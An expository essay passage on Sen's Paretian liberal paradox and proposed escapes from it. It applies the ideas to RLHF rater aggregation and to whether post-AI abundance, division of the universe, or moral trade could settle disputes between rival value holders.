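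A more popular idea is to forbid the preferences that cause the clash. The mathematician Julian Blau, in *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975), called a preference *meddlesome*, roughly, if its holder cares more about overruling somebody else's private choice than about making his own. In the proof, person 1 ranks his own options, x and y, between w and z, so he cares more about the choice between w and z. That choice is person 2's, and he wants it settled against her wishes. Person 2's preferences are meddlesome in the same way.

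For two people, this diagnosis is exactly right. With two separate pairs and no ties, each person has 24 possible rankings, which makes 576 combinations. Only four of these produce a circle, and both people are meddlesome in all four, so Sen's problem cannot arise if at least one of them is not meddlesome.

With three people, getting rid of meddlers doesn't solve it. Let Ann decide between a and b, Ben between c and d, and Cat between e and f, and give them these rankings:

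| | Best | | | | | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | f | a | d | e | b | c |
| Ben | b | c | f | a | d | e |
| Cat | d | e | b | c | f | a |

Their own choices put a above b, c above d, and e above f. All three prefer b to c, d to e, and f to a, so society's ranking is a cycle through all six outcomes. Yet none of them is meddlesome in the sense above. Ann would overrule Ben, because she prefers d to c, but her own pair, a and b, doesn't lie between d and c in her ranking. The same is true of the other two. So mild interference by several people can produce a cycle, though two people can produce one only through strong interference.

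Even where the restriction works, it amounts to hoping that people won't have the wants that cause the problem. Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* calls this a "simple-minded utopian option", since many social problems exist because some people want to do things that others think are bad. The Wardens can't drop their view about digital minds just to make a social ranking work. Geist also finds it hard to justify ruling the preferences out when an example as small as Sen's is enough to cause the problem.

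This way out is also unacceptable to some people on principle. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a *republican* idea of freedom, on which you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with you at will, even if they happen not to want to. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, shows that this idea runs into a version of Sen's paradox and that republicans can't easily escape it by restricting preferences. Your freedom would then depend on your neighbours not being nosy, and Pettit doesn't count that as freedom.

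Sen thought that the Pareto principle should give way. In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976) he separated what people prefer from what they want society to count. Prude can wish that Lewd wouldn't read the book but ask that this wish not affect what Lewd may do. The wishes that count are then no longer unanimous, so Lewd reads it. If people's rights don't already conflict with one another, one such person is enough to prevent the clash, because unanimity requires everyone. This is the filter from the last section, except that a person applies it to his own wants instead of an official doing it for him.

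Sen put his hope for freedom in people "developing values and preferences that respect each other's privacy and personal choices", in a passage that the economist Pedro Schwartz quotes for Econlib. This hope is more modest than Blau's, because people can keep their nosy wants as long as enough of them don't press them. But someone who thinks a practice is an atrocity will usually press the point.

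### Giving up the right

If Prude insists on his right not to read the book, Lewd will read it, which is Prude's last choice. Prude would do better to read it himself. The philosopher Allan Gibbard built a rule on this observation in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974). The rule lets people *waive* a right, and treats them as waiving it when using it would lead, through other people's choices, to something they like less than what they wanted to avoid. Under this rule society chooses to have Prude read the book, and the circle disappears.

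Gibbard's own example is about marriage, and Mapping Ignorance retells it with Alice, Bob and Charlie. Alice would most like to marry Bob, then Charlie, then nobody. Bob would most like to stay single, but he would rather marry Alice than see her marry Charlie. Charlie doesn't mind either way. Alice has the right to marry Charlie, and Bob has the right to refuse to marry Alice. If both use their rights, Alice marries Charlie, although she and Bob would both prefer to be married to each other.

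Waiving looks sensible here because the choice is Bob's and he has a clear reason to do it. It looks worse in the case of the book, where Prude has to do something he dislikes only because Lewd finds the idea funny. A waiver also needs the other side to cooperate. If there were two copies of the book, Lewd would be happiest if both men read it, so Prude would have waived his right for nothing unless Lewd waived his as well. Similarly, the Wardens could start creating minds in their half so that the Makers needn't, and the Makers could then create them anyway.

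### Rights as limits on action

Robert Nozick thought Sen had misunderstood what a right is. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he argued that rights are not inputs to a social ranking. Each person fixes certain features of the world by using his rights, and society chooses among the remaining options. If Prude has decided not to read and Lewd has decided to read, nothing about the book remains for society to rank.

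Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights Revisited*, formalized this idea and gave an example to show that Sen's version goes wrong. Two people each choose between a white shirt and a blue one, without knowing what the other will wear. Person 1 likes their shirts to match, and person 2 likes them to differ. If we list person 1's shirt first, his ranking from best to worst is white-white, blue-blue, blue-white, white-blue. Person 2's ranking is blue-white, white-blue, white-white, blue-blue.

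Suppose each person chooses the shirt that avoids their worst result, so person 1 wears blue and person 2 wears white. Person 1 would have preferred both shirts to be white, which differs from what happened only in the colour of his own shirt. If he has the final say over that difference in Sen's sense, society must rank two white shirts above what happened, so what happened can't be society's best outcome. Yet nobody interfered with person 1, who chose his shirt freely and guessed wrong about person 2's.

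The shirt example shows another difficulty with Sen's approach. If each person has the final say over their own shirt whatever the other wears, society must rank both in white above person 1 in blue and person 2 in white, which must rank above both in blue, which must rank above person 1 in white and person 2 in blue, which must rank above both in white. These rankings form a circle, even though they don't depend on any unanimous wish. Sen's minimal liberalism avoids the problem only because it gives each person the final say over so little.

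Gaertner and colleagues therefore describe rights as a *game form*, a list of what each person may do and what results from each combination of actions. The list doesn't include anyone's preferences. A right to choose your shirt means that you may wear either shirt, and it doesn't determine which result society should prefer. Many social choice theorists have come to think this is a better account of rights than Sen's, although he defended his own.

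It removes the contradiction, since there is no longer a social ranking that could be circular. But if Prude and Lewd are each free to read the book or not, Lewd reads it, and both still wish Prude had read it instead. A game form with those preferences is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side has a choice that it prefers whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than they could have been when both make that choice. The Wardens and the Makers are in the same position. Nozick could tell them that they have no grounds for complaint, since each has decided what it had a right to decide. They might agree and still be unhappy with the result.

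One can also narrow the right itself. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a liberalism that protects a person's choice only between options that make no difference to anyone else's utility, meaning how well the outcome satisfies them, is compatible with following unanimous wishes about results that are certain. The proof requires conditions that include making society's utility a weighted sum of everyone's. This narrower right protects a person's choice of wallpaper if nobody else minds it, but it gives Lewd no protection, because Prude minds what Lewd reads. If even one person cares about everything that happens anywhere, the right protects almost no choices, because almost every choice affects that person's utility.

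### A contract between Prude and Lewd

If both men would prefer Prude to read the book, perhaps they should agree that Prude will read it and Lewd won't. Each gives up a right in return for something he values more, and a liberal can hardly object to a bargain that both sides want.

Once they have signed, each would like to cheat. Prude would rather leave the book on his bedside table, and Lewd would rather borrow a copy from a friend. Sen objected that enforcing the contract would threaten the liberty it was supposed to be compatible with, since somebody would have to make sure that Prude was reading and that Lewd wasn't. A contributor to Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) describes what enforcement would involve. If Lewd reads the book a week later for fun, the state orders him to pay Prude a penalty and imprisons him if he won't. Courts refuse to enforce many agreements that people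 make freely, and this contract seems a good candidate for refusal.

Sen has a strong objection to having the state police private reading, but it doesn't show that such contracts are impossible, since the two men might trust each other. They also might not want to sign. If Prude respects Lewd's freedom in the way Sen described, he might be ashamed to propose the deal.

Schwartz suggests a bargain that needs much less policing. If Lewd owns the only copy, he can sell it unread to Prude, who locks it away with its pages uncut. Prude gets his favourite outcome, and Lewd gets enough money to make up for his least favourite outcome. The law only has to protect Prude's ownership of a book, which it does anyway. Schwartz concludes that markets and private property stop conflicts like this one from spreading, and he complains that Sen's book never mentions private property.

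His solution works only if there is a single copy, because Prude can lock up a book but not everything Lewd might read. The Wardens could pay the Makers to promise not to create digital minds, but the Makers could break that promise in any of billions of galaxies. The price might also be very high if the Makers want the minds themselves and not wealth. The discussion of dividing the universe, below, covers whether powers with no court above them can make such deals binding.

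### People who see the same thing differently

Everything so far assumes that people agree about what the outcomes are and disagree only about which is better. Chung (2018), in *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World*, drops that assumption. In his framework each person has a perspective as well as a ranking, so two people can perceive the same outcome differently. Chung finds that as perspectives become more diverse, it quickly gets harder to find a social choice consistent with everyone's basic rights. According to Mapping Ignorance, some philosophers had hoped that such differences might instead soften Sen's paradox.

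The Makers may see a computer full of digital minds as a city, and whoever runs it as its government, while the Wardens may see it as a prison. The two powers would then disagree about whether what happens in the Makers' half is the Makers' private business, since hardly anyone thinks a right to run one's own affairs includes a right to keep prisoners. The Makers may think they are only defending their own territory.

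### Raters who train chatbots

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra 2023) applies Sen's theorem to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), one of the methods companies use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the program scores highly. Mishra treats the raters as Sen's voters. He concludes that no democratic way of combining their judgements can respect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater, so RLHF cannot align an AI system with everybody.

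His example has two raters and three possible answers about a political party:

- answer 1 is that the party is fascist;
- answer 2 is that it isn't;
- answer 3 is that its agenda is complicated and fits neither description.

Rater A ranks the answers 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts answer 3 above answer 1 and answer 2 above answer 3, and that this clashes with the Pareto principle. There is no clash, because the raters agree only that answer 3 is better than answer 1, and the ranking 2, 3, 1 respects that.

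To produce Sen's circle, rater B would have to rank the answers 1, 2, 3. But B wants to defend the party, and this ranking would mean B most wants the chatbot to call it fascist, which makes no sense. Lewd's ranking makes sense because the outcomes in Sen's story differ in who reads the book, and a man can want somebody else to read it. Mishra's outcomes differ only in what one chatbot tells everyone.

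A faulty example does not refute the theorem. A more serious doubt is whether the chatbot's view of a political party is anybody's private matter. Rater A's own opinion of the party is his business, but what a chatbot tells millions of people about it also concerns the party, its voters and everyone who asks. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a mathematical paper about comparing preferences, makes the related point that Sen's condition is sensible when the options describe personal matters, such as the colour of someone's wallpaper, but inappropriate in settings such as surveillance, where the options do not completely describe the state of society. A chatbot's answer does not completely describe the state of society either.

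Mishra's better example is a student who would rather not encounter language he considers racist when he uses a chatbot in class. This is much closer to choosing wallpaper, and there is a simple remedy if the chatbot can talk to different students in different ways. Mishra recommends building models for particular groups of users instead of one for everybody. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues for adapting models to individuals, within limits that "preserve universal standards". But a personal chatbot has the same limit as a private galaxy. It satisfies the student who dislikes hearing certain words but does nothing for the one who can't bear the thought of anyone hearing them.

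The theorem also doesn't carry over to RLHF as directly as Mishra suggests. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters in the standard theory rank a fixed list of options, whereas each rater sees a few pairs from an unlimited range of possible answers. Training also has to produce scores for answers that no rater has seen. Dai and Fleisig therefore think the usual conditions need rewriting before anyone applies them to RLHF, and they rewrite several, including unanimity. They also warn against taking impossibility theorems as proof that public input can't work, because which conditions matter depends on what people are deciding.

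Some researchers have instead looked for ways to deal with circles. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes that when majorities of raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the chatbot should choose among the three answers at random, with suitable probabilities. This is reasonable when none of the answers has a better claim than the others. It wouldn't solve the problem of Prude and Lewd, because whichever outcome is drawn, society has either overruled one man about his own reading or ignored what they both want.

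*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the more practical point that a company that pools the judgements of unrepresentative contractors has already adopted a rule for combining preferences, whether or not it meant to. Personalization and lotteries at least make the rule more explicit, although the survey notes that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

The remaining option is to stop treating preferences as decisive. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that a designer who brings in outside standards is no longer bound by the impossibility theorems, because the result need not depend only on what individuals prefer. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats people's preferences as evidence about how an AI system should behave, but not as the final standard. In Sen's example, this would mean letting Lewd read the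 book and telling both men that their agreement about Prude doesn't count, which is how most liberal countries already treat books.

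## What more wealth does to each kind of want

Sen's theorem leaves open whether people would care less about a quarrel if they were richer. According to the abundance argument, they would. Testing this requires estimates of what an extra unit of wealth is worth, which depends a great deal on the kind of want it is used to satisfy.

### Drexler's case for sharing

Drexler's 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* began with the usual picture of two parties dividing a fixed stock, so one can gain only if the other loses. Ordinary growth hardly changes this picture. Suppose each party has 0.5 of a total of 1, and the total rises to 1.5. If one party takes 90% of the new total, the other gets 0.15, far less than the 0.5 it had before.

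If the total rises to 1,000 instead, the party left with 10% has 100, or two hundred times what it started with. Both sides now gain enormously under a wide range of divisions. Drexler calls this range "Paretotopia", because almost everyone would prefer any outcome in it to the present. In his example, billionaires could stay on top and build starships, while the world's poorest people would have orbital spacecraft.

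This matters to today's leaders because the increase could come soon. Drexler's 2024 essay of the same title gives 3.5% a year as the usual rate of world growth. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, which is too far off to affect plans for war. Drexler thinks AI could bring it within the period leaders already plan for.

Drexler also assumes, for illustration, that the value of resources is *logarithmic*, so every doubling adds the same amount of value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and moving from half of the total to 90% of it is less than one. A party that tries to take the larger share risks a conflict in which it could lose all ten doublings. He concludes that trying to take everything has a negative expected gain once the risk is included, and that fighting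 over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd.

### To split or to gamble

The example of the Wardens and the Makers shows how much of this depends on the logarithm. Suppose each power holds 0.5, and AI will raise the total from 1 to 1,000. They can split it evenly and have 500 each. Or the Wardens can try to seize 90%, which leaves them with 900 if they succeed and their original 0.5 if they fail.

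**Logarithmic value.** Using natural logarithms, the split is worth ln 500, or 6.21, to the Wardens. Success is worth ln 900, or 6.80, and failure is worth ln 0.5, or −0.69. Compared with the split, success would add 0.59 and failure would subtract 6.91. If *p* is the chance of failure, the gamble is better than the split only when 0.59 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 6.91 × *p*, which means *p* must be below about 7.8%. After millionfold growth, failure would subtract 13.82 and the limit would be 4.1%. If the total grew only by half, failure would subtract 0.41, and the Wardens should gamble at any chance of failure below 59%.

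**Value linear in resources.** If the Wardens value each unit as much as the last, they prefer a chance of 900 to a certain 500 whenever the chance of failure is below four ninths, or about 44%. More growth doesn't help, because that limit stays at least that high however large the total becomes.

Accepting a 44% chance of losing nearly everything sounds mad to most people, but it follows from a view that some philosophers take seriously. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that the gap between today's world and what most people would call utopia may be very small beside the gap between that utopia and the best futures we could achieve. Someone who believes this won't think that a comfortable half is nearly as good as the whole. MacAskill's own illustration uses the same arithmetic. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and a surviving future would on average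 be 10% as good as the best feasible one, then raising that 10% to 12.5% is worth as much as removing the risk to survival altogether. (He uses this to argue for work on making good futures better, and he denies that one should maximise the good by any means available.)

**A practice that must happen nowhere.** Suppose the Wardens care only that nobody creates digital minds anywhere, and the Makers will create them in whatever territory they have. The split is then worth nothing to the Wardens, and so is the 0.5 they would fall back to. Winning 90% would also be worth nothing, unless it let them dictate what happens in the other 10%. Only full control has any value to them, so even a one-in-a-million chance of it beats the split.

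The table gives the highest chance of failure at which the gamble still pays.

| What the Wardens value | Total grows to 1.5 | Total grows to 1,000 | Total grows to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, logarithmically | 59% | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Resources, linearly | 71% | 44% | 44% |
| No digital minds anywhere (gambling for full control) | anything short of certain failure | the same | the same |

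Only the top row behaves as Drexler hopes all the way along.

### The prize that doesn't shrink

Even in the top row, growth doesn't make the larger share less attractive in itself. The extra value of 90% over 50% is ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, or about 0.59, whether the total is 1 or a trillion. If the Wardens had logarithmic value and could seize the larger share without risk, they would do it at every level of wealth. The limit in the table falls only because they have more to lose in a richer world.

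Drexler needs a further argument to make the extra share look small, and he gives it in a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. For somebody who lives on $100,000 a year, the logarithm gives the same value to going from $100,000 to $200,000 as to going from $100 million to $200 million. But most people would be much keener to double what they have than to double a windfall that has already changed their life. Drexler infers that the value people see in an outcome depends on how much they have when they judge it. The Wardens judge from 0.5, and both 500 and 900 are far more than they have ever had, so the difference between them seems small to them.

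That is a plausible point about people, though it means giving up the logarithm that the rest of the argument uses. It also depends on the Wardens making one decision about the whole thousandfold growth, and Drexler acknowledges that a series of small decisions is different. If the wealth instead arrives one doubling at a time and they consider only the next one, the total goes from 1 to 2, the split gives them 1, a successful grab gives them 1.8, and failure leaves them with 0.5. The gamble is now worth taking at any chance of failure below 46%. An actor that made ten such decisions in a row might never notice that it was facing Paretotopia.

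The split may not be available, either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Drexler for the hope that scarcity might largely disappear as a cause of conflict, and a forthcoming paper by Jens Jørund Tyssedal for the contrary view that AI can't end scarcity. They also point out that writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth, because a state that fears being overtaken may prefer to fight early. If the Wardens are sure that the Makers will otherwise take 90%, they must choose between the gamble and a certain 100. Even with logarithmic value, the gamble is then the better choice if its chance of failure is below 29%.

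In the other direction, failure might be much worse than going back to the start. In their 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse predict that as people get richer, they will spend a larger percentage of their wealth on staying alive. People would therefore take fewer risks with a war or a dangerous technology, provided they get rich before the danger arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the United States and China to compete by default for a greater share of the world's resources, perhaps with some sabotage, but they think cooperation would be more rational where it leads to abundance.

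### Rank and power

Drexler thinks it helps prevent conflict that people can fully satisfy some desires, and that many people can use the same information at once. But he doesn't claim that growth removes every motive for conflict, and he lists two kinds of want that he sees as problems.

One kind of want is for positional goods. His answer is that the rich can keep their lead while everyone else becomes comfortable. This should please people who want to keep their rank, but it doesn't help those who want a higher one.

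Somebody who cares only about their fraction of the total may also be indifferent to growth. If the Wardens fail and the Makers get everything else, the Wardens' share falls to 0.05%, and the limit is 44%, as it was with linear value. If the fight instead prevents the growth, each power still has half of the old total. The Wardens then have the same 50% that the split would have given them, so by their own standard they have lost nothing, and they can gamble at any odds.

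The other want is for power over other people, which Drexler says "remains problematic". He believes that technology could make every party secure no matter what its neighbours own, but leaves the details for another occasion. Security would satisfy a party that seeks power out of fear, but not the Wardens, who want power over the Makers to stop them from doing something in their own territory. Drexler also acknowledges that a framework built on resources captures only one side of conflict. Wars over religion and ethnicity may have started as quarrels over land, but he thinks the effects of that competition would persist even if the competition vanished.

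### Why the rich are hard to buy off

Most people with universe-wide wants also want things for themselves, so one might hope to pay them to put up with what they dislike. Consider a Warden who gets ln(wealth) from what she owns, plus an extra amount, β, if nobody creates digital minds in the Makers' half. The size of β is how much she cares. She will pay a share *s* of her wealth *W* to get her way, up to the point where

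ln((1 − *s*)*W*) + β = ln *W*.

Her wealth cancels out, which leaves *s* = 1 − e^(−β). If β is 0.1, she'll pay up to 9.5% of whatever she has. That is $9,500 if she has $100,000, and $9.5 million if she has $100 million.

The price of her consent rises in the same way. To accept the digital minds, she would need a payment of e^β − 1 of her wealth, or 10.5%, to make up for losing β. If she represents a power with 500 units, the Makers would have to pay her about 53, more than fifty times what the whole world owned before the growth.

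The Makers are richer too, but this doesn't bring a deal any closer. If they care about creating digital minds as much as she cares about preventing it, and have the same wealth, they will pay at most 9.5% of that wealth for permission and she will ask for 10.5%. The gap is the same share of their wealth whether they each have half a unit or 500.

This happens because each extra unit of wealth matters less as people get richer. That gives them less reason to fight over wealth, but it also means it takes more wealth to compensate them for something money can't replace. If the Warden valued her wealth linearly, β would be worth the same sum to her however rich she was, and after thousandfold growth the Makers could buy her off with a small fraction of their wealth.

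But a mild want of this kind needn't make her reckless. Suppose winning 90% would let the Wardens impose their ban on the Makers' remaining territory, so that success is worth an extra β. With β at 0.1, the highest chance of failure they would accept rises only from 7.8% to 9.1%. They would need a β of about 5 to accept as much risk as someone with linear value, and a person who cares that much would give up more than 99% of her wealth to see the ban imposed. Many people fall between those two cases and would refuse every offer but still not go to war.

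All this assumes that β stays the same as people get richer. The evidence on what people pay, discussed later, bears on whether concern for how others live keeps pace with wealth.

### A little generosity goes a long way

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that abundance favours sharing. Nobody knows who will build the most powerful systems, and for most people each extra dollar matters less than the last. Most parties would therefore benefit from agreeing in advance to share the gains, much as people benefit from buying insurance. For someone with logarithmic utility, a coin toss between 900 and 100 is worth the same as a certain 300, while an even split guarantees 500.

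Bostrom and colleagues think much the same is true of power. Most people would rather be sure of running their own life than have a 10% chance of running ten lives and a 90% chance of running none. But the insurance argument favors gambling for someone who wants a practice to happen nowhere. Splitting control is worth nothing to them, while a coin toss for full control is worth half as much as having it. If the other side wanted the practice everywhere and would accept nothing less, both might prefer the coin toss.

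Growth also lets a state be generous with a smaller share of its income. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of it could give every person on Earth $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and entertainment. World output would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. An even richer state might be able to give everyone abroad an excellent life with 0.1% of its income. It may then hardly matter whether the state gives 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gives something. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity, and they think ensuring it matters more than raising the average level of altruism.

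They say it can satisfy only values that are *resource-satiable*, meet no direct opposition, and compete with more popular values only for resources. A plan to save every species of beetle probably qualifies, since people are likely to object only to the resources it would use. A wish that nobody anywhere create digital minds does not, because the Makers would oppose it even if it used no resources.

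One of their own examples shows how growth can make such opposition worse. A planner cares mostly about what people like to eat and only slightly about animals. In a poor country, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. As the country gets richer, the cost of ending it matters less, until she brings in a law to discourage it. The animals gain, and with better substitutes for meat, people may hardly mind. But a power with a slight distaste for what its neighbours do could reason the same way, and act on that distaste once it is rich enough to afford to.

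### What the very rich would spend it on

Forethought concludes more generally in *Convergence and Compromise* that people satisfy their quickly satiated wants first, so as they get richer, they spend more of each extra dollar on the wants that satiate most slowly. Those wants eventually account for nearly all their spending, even if they began as a minor interest.

In its 2026 essay on moral public goods, Forethought gives a formula in which a person gets √*x* units of value from spending *x* dollars on basics such as food and shelter, and 0.025 units from every dollar spent on simulations of himself. The first dollars do far more good on basics, but the value of each additional dollar there falls, reaching 0.025 at $400. He spends everything beyond that on simulations. If he has $500, he spends 80% of it on basics, and if he has $10,000, he spends 4%. A dictator with $100 trillion would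 still spend $400 on basics and the rest on simulations, which a man with the same tastes but less than $400 would never have bought.

Forethought stresses that the want that wealth satisfies most slowly needn't be a kind one. It might be to spread an ideology. Rich people do run out of things to buy for themselves, which is the usual reassurance in the abundance argument. But they then have trillions to spend on their remaining wants, and for some of them those will be about how everyone else lives.

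There is some evidence against the idea that people spend a larger share of their money on slowly satiating wants as they get richer. Forethought estimates that billionaires own around $16 trillion, so at a 5% return they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Within rich countries, wealthier people may even give a smaller proportion than others do. Forethought also notes that people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others very rarely change how much they give. This suggests that people give a fixed fraction of their money to good causes whatever their circumstances, in which case a thousandfold increase in wealth would leave that fraction unchanged. But philanthropy is a poor measure of all slowly satiating wants, because it leaves out money that billionaires spend on rockets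 or keep for the sake of control.

### What if every want has a limit?

Perhaps nobody has linear wants. It is hard to believe that anyone could care twice as much about two billion happy galaxies as about one billion, even if they say that two billion would be twice as good. Forethought is "massively uncertain" about what people will want after such a change, and one possibility it considers is a want that rises steadily up to some threshold and then stops.

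If all wants for resources have a ceiling, the abundance argument is much stronger than it was with logarithms. Suppose the value of wealth *W* is *W*/(*W* + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The Wardens get 0.998 from the split, 0.999 from a successful grab and 0.333 from a failed one. They should gamble only if the chance of failure is below 0.13%, or about one in 750. This threshold falls towards zero as the total grows, because the extra value of the larger share shrinks, as Drexler wanted it to.

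Forethought replies that a few people with linear wants could still end up with most of the resources. They would take risky bets that satisfied people decline, and they would trade nearby resources for distant ones that somebody else may already occupy. This seems right, but such trades are voluntary, and a person who already has all she wants loses little by trading.

A ceiling helps less with a prohibition. The wish that a practice happen nowhere already has a ceiling, because it is fully satisfied once the practice is gone, but it stays unmet as long as the Makers continue. Ceilings also make people harder to buy off. If a Warden stops caring about wealth beyond 10 units and owns 500, she can spend 490 on stopping the Makers without giving up anything she values, and no payment from the Makers would be worth anything to her.

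## Can rivals divide the universe or trade across their values?

Money is worth little to a Warden who already owns more than she can use. The Makers could instead offer to treat their digital minds better or leave some region of space alone, and she might give them something in return that matters more to them than to her.

### Trading on moral differences

The philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes two friends who make a deal of this kind. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much farm animals suffer. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty, doesn't think animals matter morally, and eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1% of her income to the poor. Neither persuades the other to change their moral views, but Paul's small sacrifice sends several hundred dollars a year to a cause he cares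 about, and Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals at a modest cost.

Ord calls this *moral trade*. In its pure form, it is an exchange that makes the world better by the moral standards of each party. (He also counts mixed cases, such as Victoria paying a stranger to give up meat, where one side gains only money.)

People can trade even when they directly oppose each other. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam, which they both support. This works even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then think the two original gifts together do as much good as $500 to their own side alone. Sending $2,000 to Oxfam is better if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there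 as it does with their own side's campaigners.

Strangers have made such deals too. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states to swap votes. In 2000, for example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state would vote for Al Gore, and in return a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. A federal appeals court later ruled the swaps lawful. Even so, Ord finds strikingly little trade of this kind, and hardly any institutions that make it easier.

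### The Milky Way for some and the other galaxies for others

Forethought applies the idea to the whole cosmos. Suppose most people have ordinary moral views and would think the future nearly as good as it could be if the Milky Way became a utopia, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. If the majority took the Milky Way and the utilitarians took every other galaxy within reach, each group would get almost everything it wants. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill gives a version in which environmentalists keep the Earth.

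Other differences could support a deal. Some people might want rocky planets to live on, and others might want to leave the most beautiful regions alone. Some might want resources now, while others can wait. People who don't mind risk could take the distant galaxies that aliens may already occupy.

How much the parties gain from trade depends on how differently they value things. Suppose the Wardens value all the nearby resources at 100 points and all the distant ones at 1, and the Makers value them the other way round. If each takes half of both, they each score 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If the Wardens take everything nearby and the Makers take everything far away, they each score 100.

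Suppose the Wardens now mind what the Makers do with the distant resources, and lose *c* points if the Makers use all of them and *c*/2 if the Makers use half. An even split is then worth 50.5 − *c*/2 to the Wardens, and full specialisation is worth 100 − *c*.

| *c* | Wardens' score, even split | Wardens' score, full specialisation | Most distant resources they would let the Makers have in return for all the nearby ones |
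|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5 | 100 | 100% |
| 10 | 45.5 | 90 | 100% |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 999 | −449 | −899 | 55% |
| 4,999 | −2,449 | −4,899 | 51% |
| 9,999 | −4,949 | −9,899 | 50.5% |

If the Wardens mind a little, with *c* at 10, specialising still nearly doubles their score. The gain disappears when *c* reaches 99, but the Wardens can still offer the Makers some extra distant resources, rather than all of them, in exchange for the Makers' half of the nearby ones. That half is worth 50 points to the Wardens but only half a point to the Makers, who would give it up for an extra half a percent of the distant resources. When *c* is 999, both sides therefore gain from any deal that gives the Wardens everything nearby and the Makers between 50.5% and 55% of the rest. The range narrows as *c* rises and disappears at 9,999.

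Above that, the trade reverses, and the Wardens would hand over their half of the nearby resources, including their home, to stop the Makers from using another half a percent of the distant ones.

External wants therefore make the terms of a deal worse long before they rule one out. The deals that remain possible may not do the Wardens much good. With *c* at 999, the best deal they can hope for raises their score from −449 to −404, while control of everything would give them 101. If they didn't mind what the Makers did, specialising would give them 100 and control of everything would still give them 101. Their dislike of the Makers' way of life increases what they would gain by taking over instead of making a deal from 1 point to 505, even though both sides still prefer some bargain to an even split.

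### Where there is little or nothing to trade

The cosmic division works because the two sides care most about different places. It fails when they want opposite things for the same place. Suppose one person thinks the natural world is full of suffering and should be eliminated, while another thinks life in an environment run entirely by AI would be torture. If both are talking about the Earth, giving one of them a distant galaxy doesn't resolve the conflict.

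Commenters debating such divisions on an online forum disagreed about how often this happens. A critic said that people who value nature in itself can't compromise with people who think it is mostly suffering. A defender replied that a division only needs to suit the values people actually hold. The defender argued that people who see nature as mostly suffering, such as the writer Brian Tomasik, usually care about the total amount of suffering, so distant galaxies should matter to them far more than the Earth does. The defender thought that very few people care only about whether any suffering exists on Earth. The critic answered that Tomasik and people who value nature in itself both exist, so somebody loses in any possible future.

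Both offered only examples. The defender may be right that few people care only about the Earth, but those who care about more than the Earth aren't necessarily easy to satisfy. Someone who cares about suffering everywhere has a large *c* for what happens in the distant galaxies, where there would be far more minds that could suffer.

The defender did concede the case of contested holy places. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it, and neither group would accept a different site.

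The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that many disputes are indivisible. One side can pay the other or give way on a different issue. The two sides can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. In 1870, France and Prussia went to war after a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Nobody seems to have suggested that the candidates take alternate years, because this would have broken too many conventions for any court to accept. Fearon concludes that domestic politics, rather than the issues themselves, usually makes such issues indivisible. This may not help negotiators, since many believers might take an offer of money for a holy place as an insult. Ord suggests that a special currency that could buy only moral services might make people less uncomfortable about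 putting a price on sacred things.

Some people's utopia is a disaster to others. Suppose each side gains 1 point if its own utopia fills the universe and loses 3 if the other's does. An even split gives each side 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Both would prefer an empty universe, which scores 0, so they could agree that neither will build anything. This is Rebecca and Christopher's bargain without the Oxfam donation. However, each side would like to start building as soon as the other has stopped. If each side lost only half a point when the other's utopia filled the universe, they would have no reason to make this deal, because an even split would be worth 0.25 to each and no other use of the universe would be better for both.

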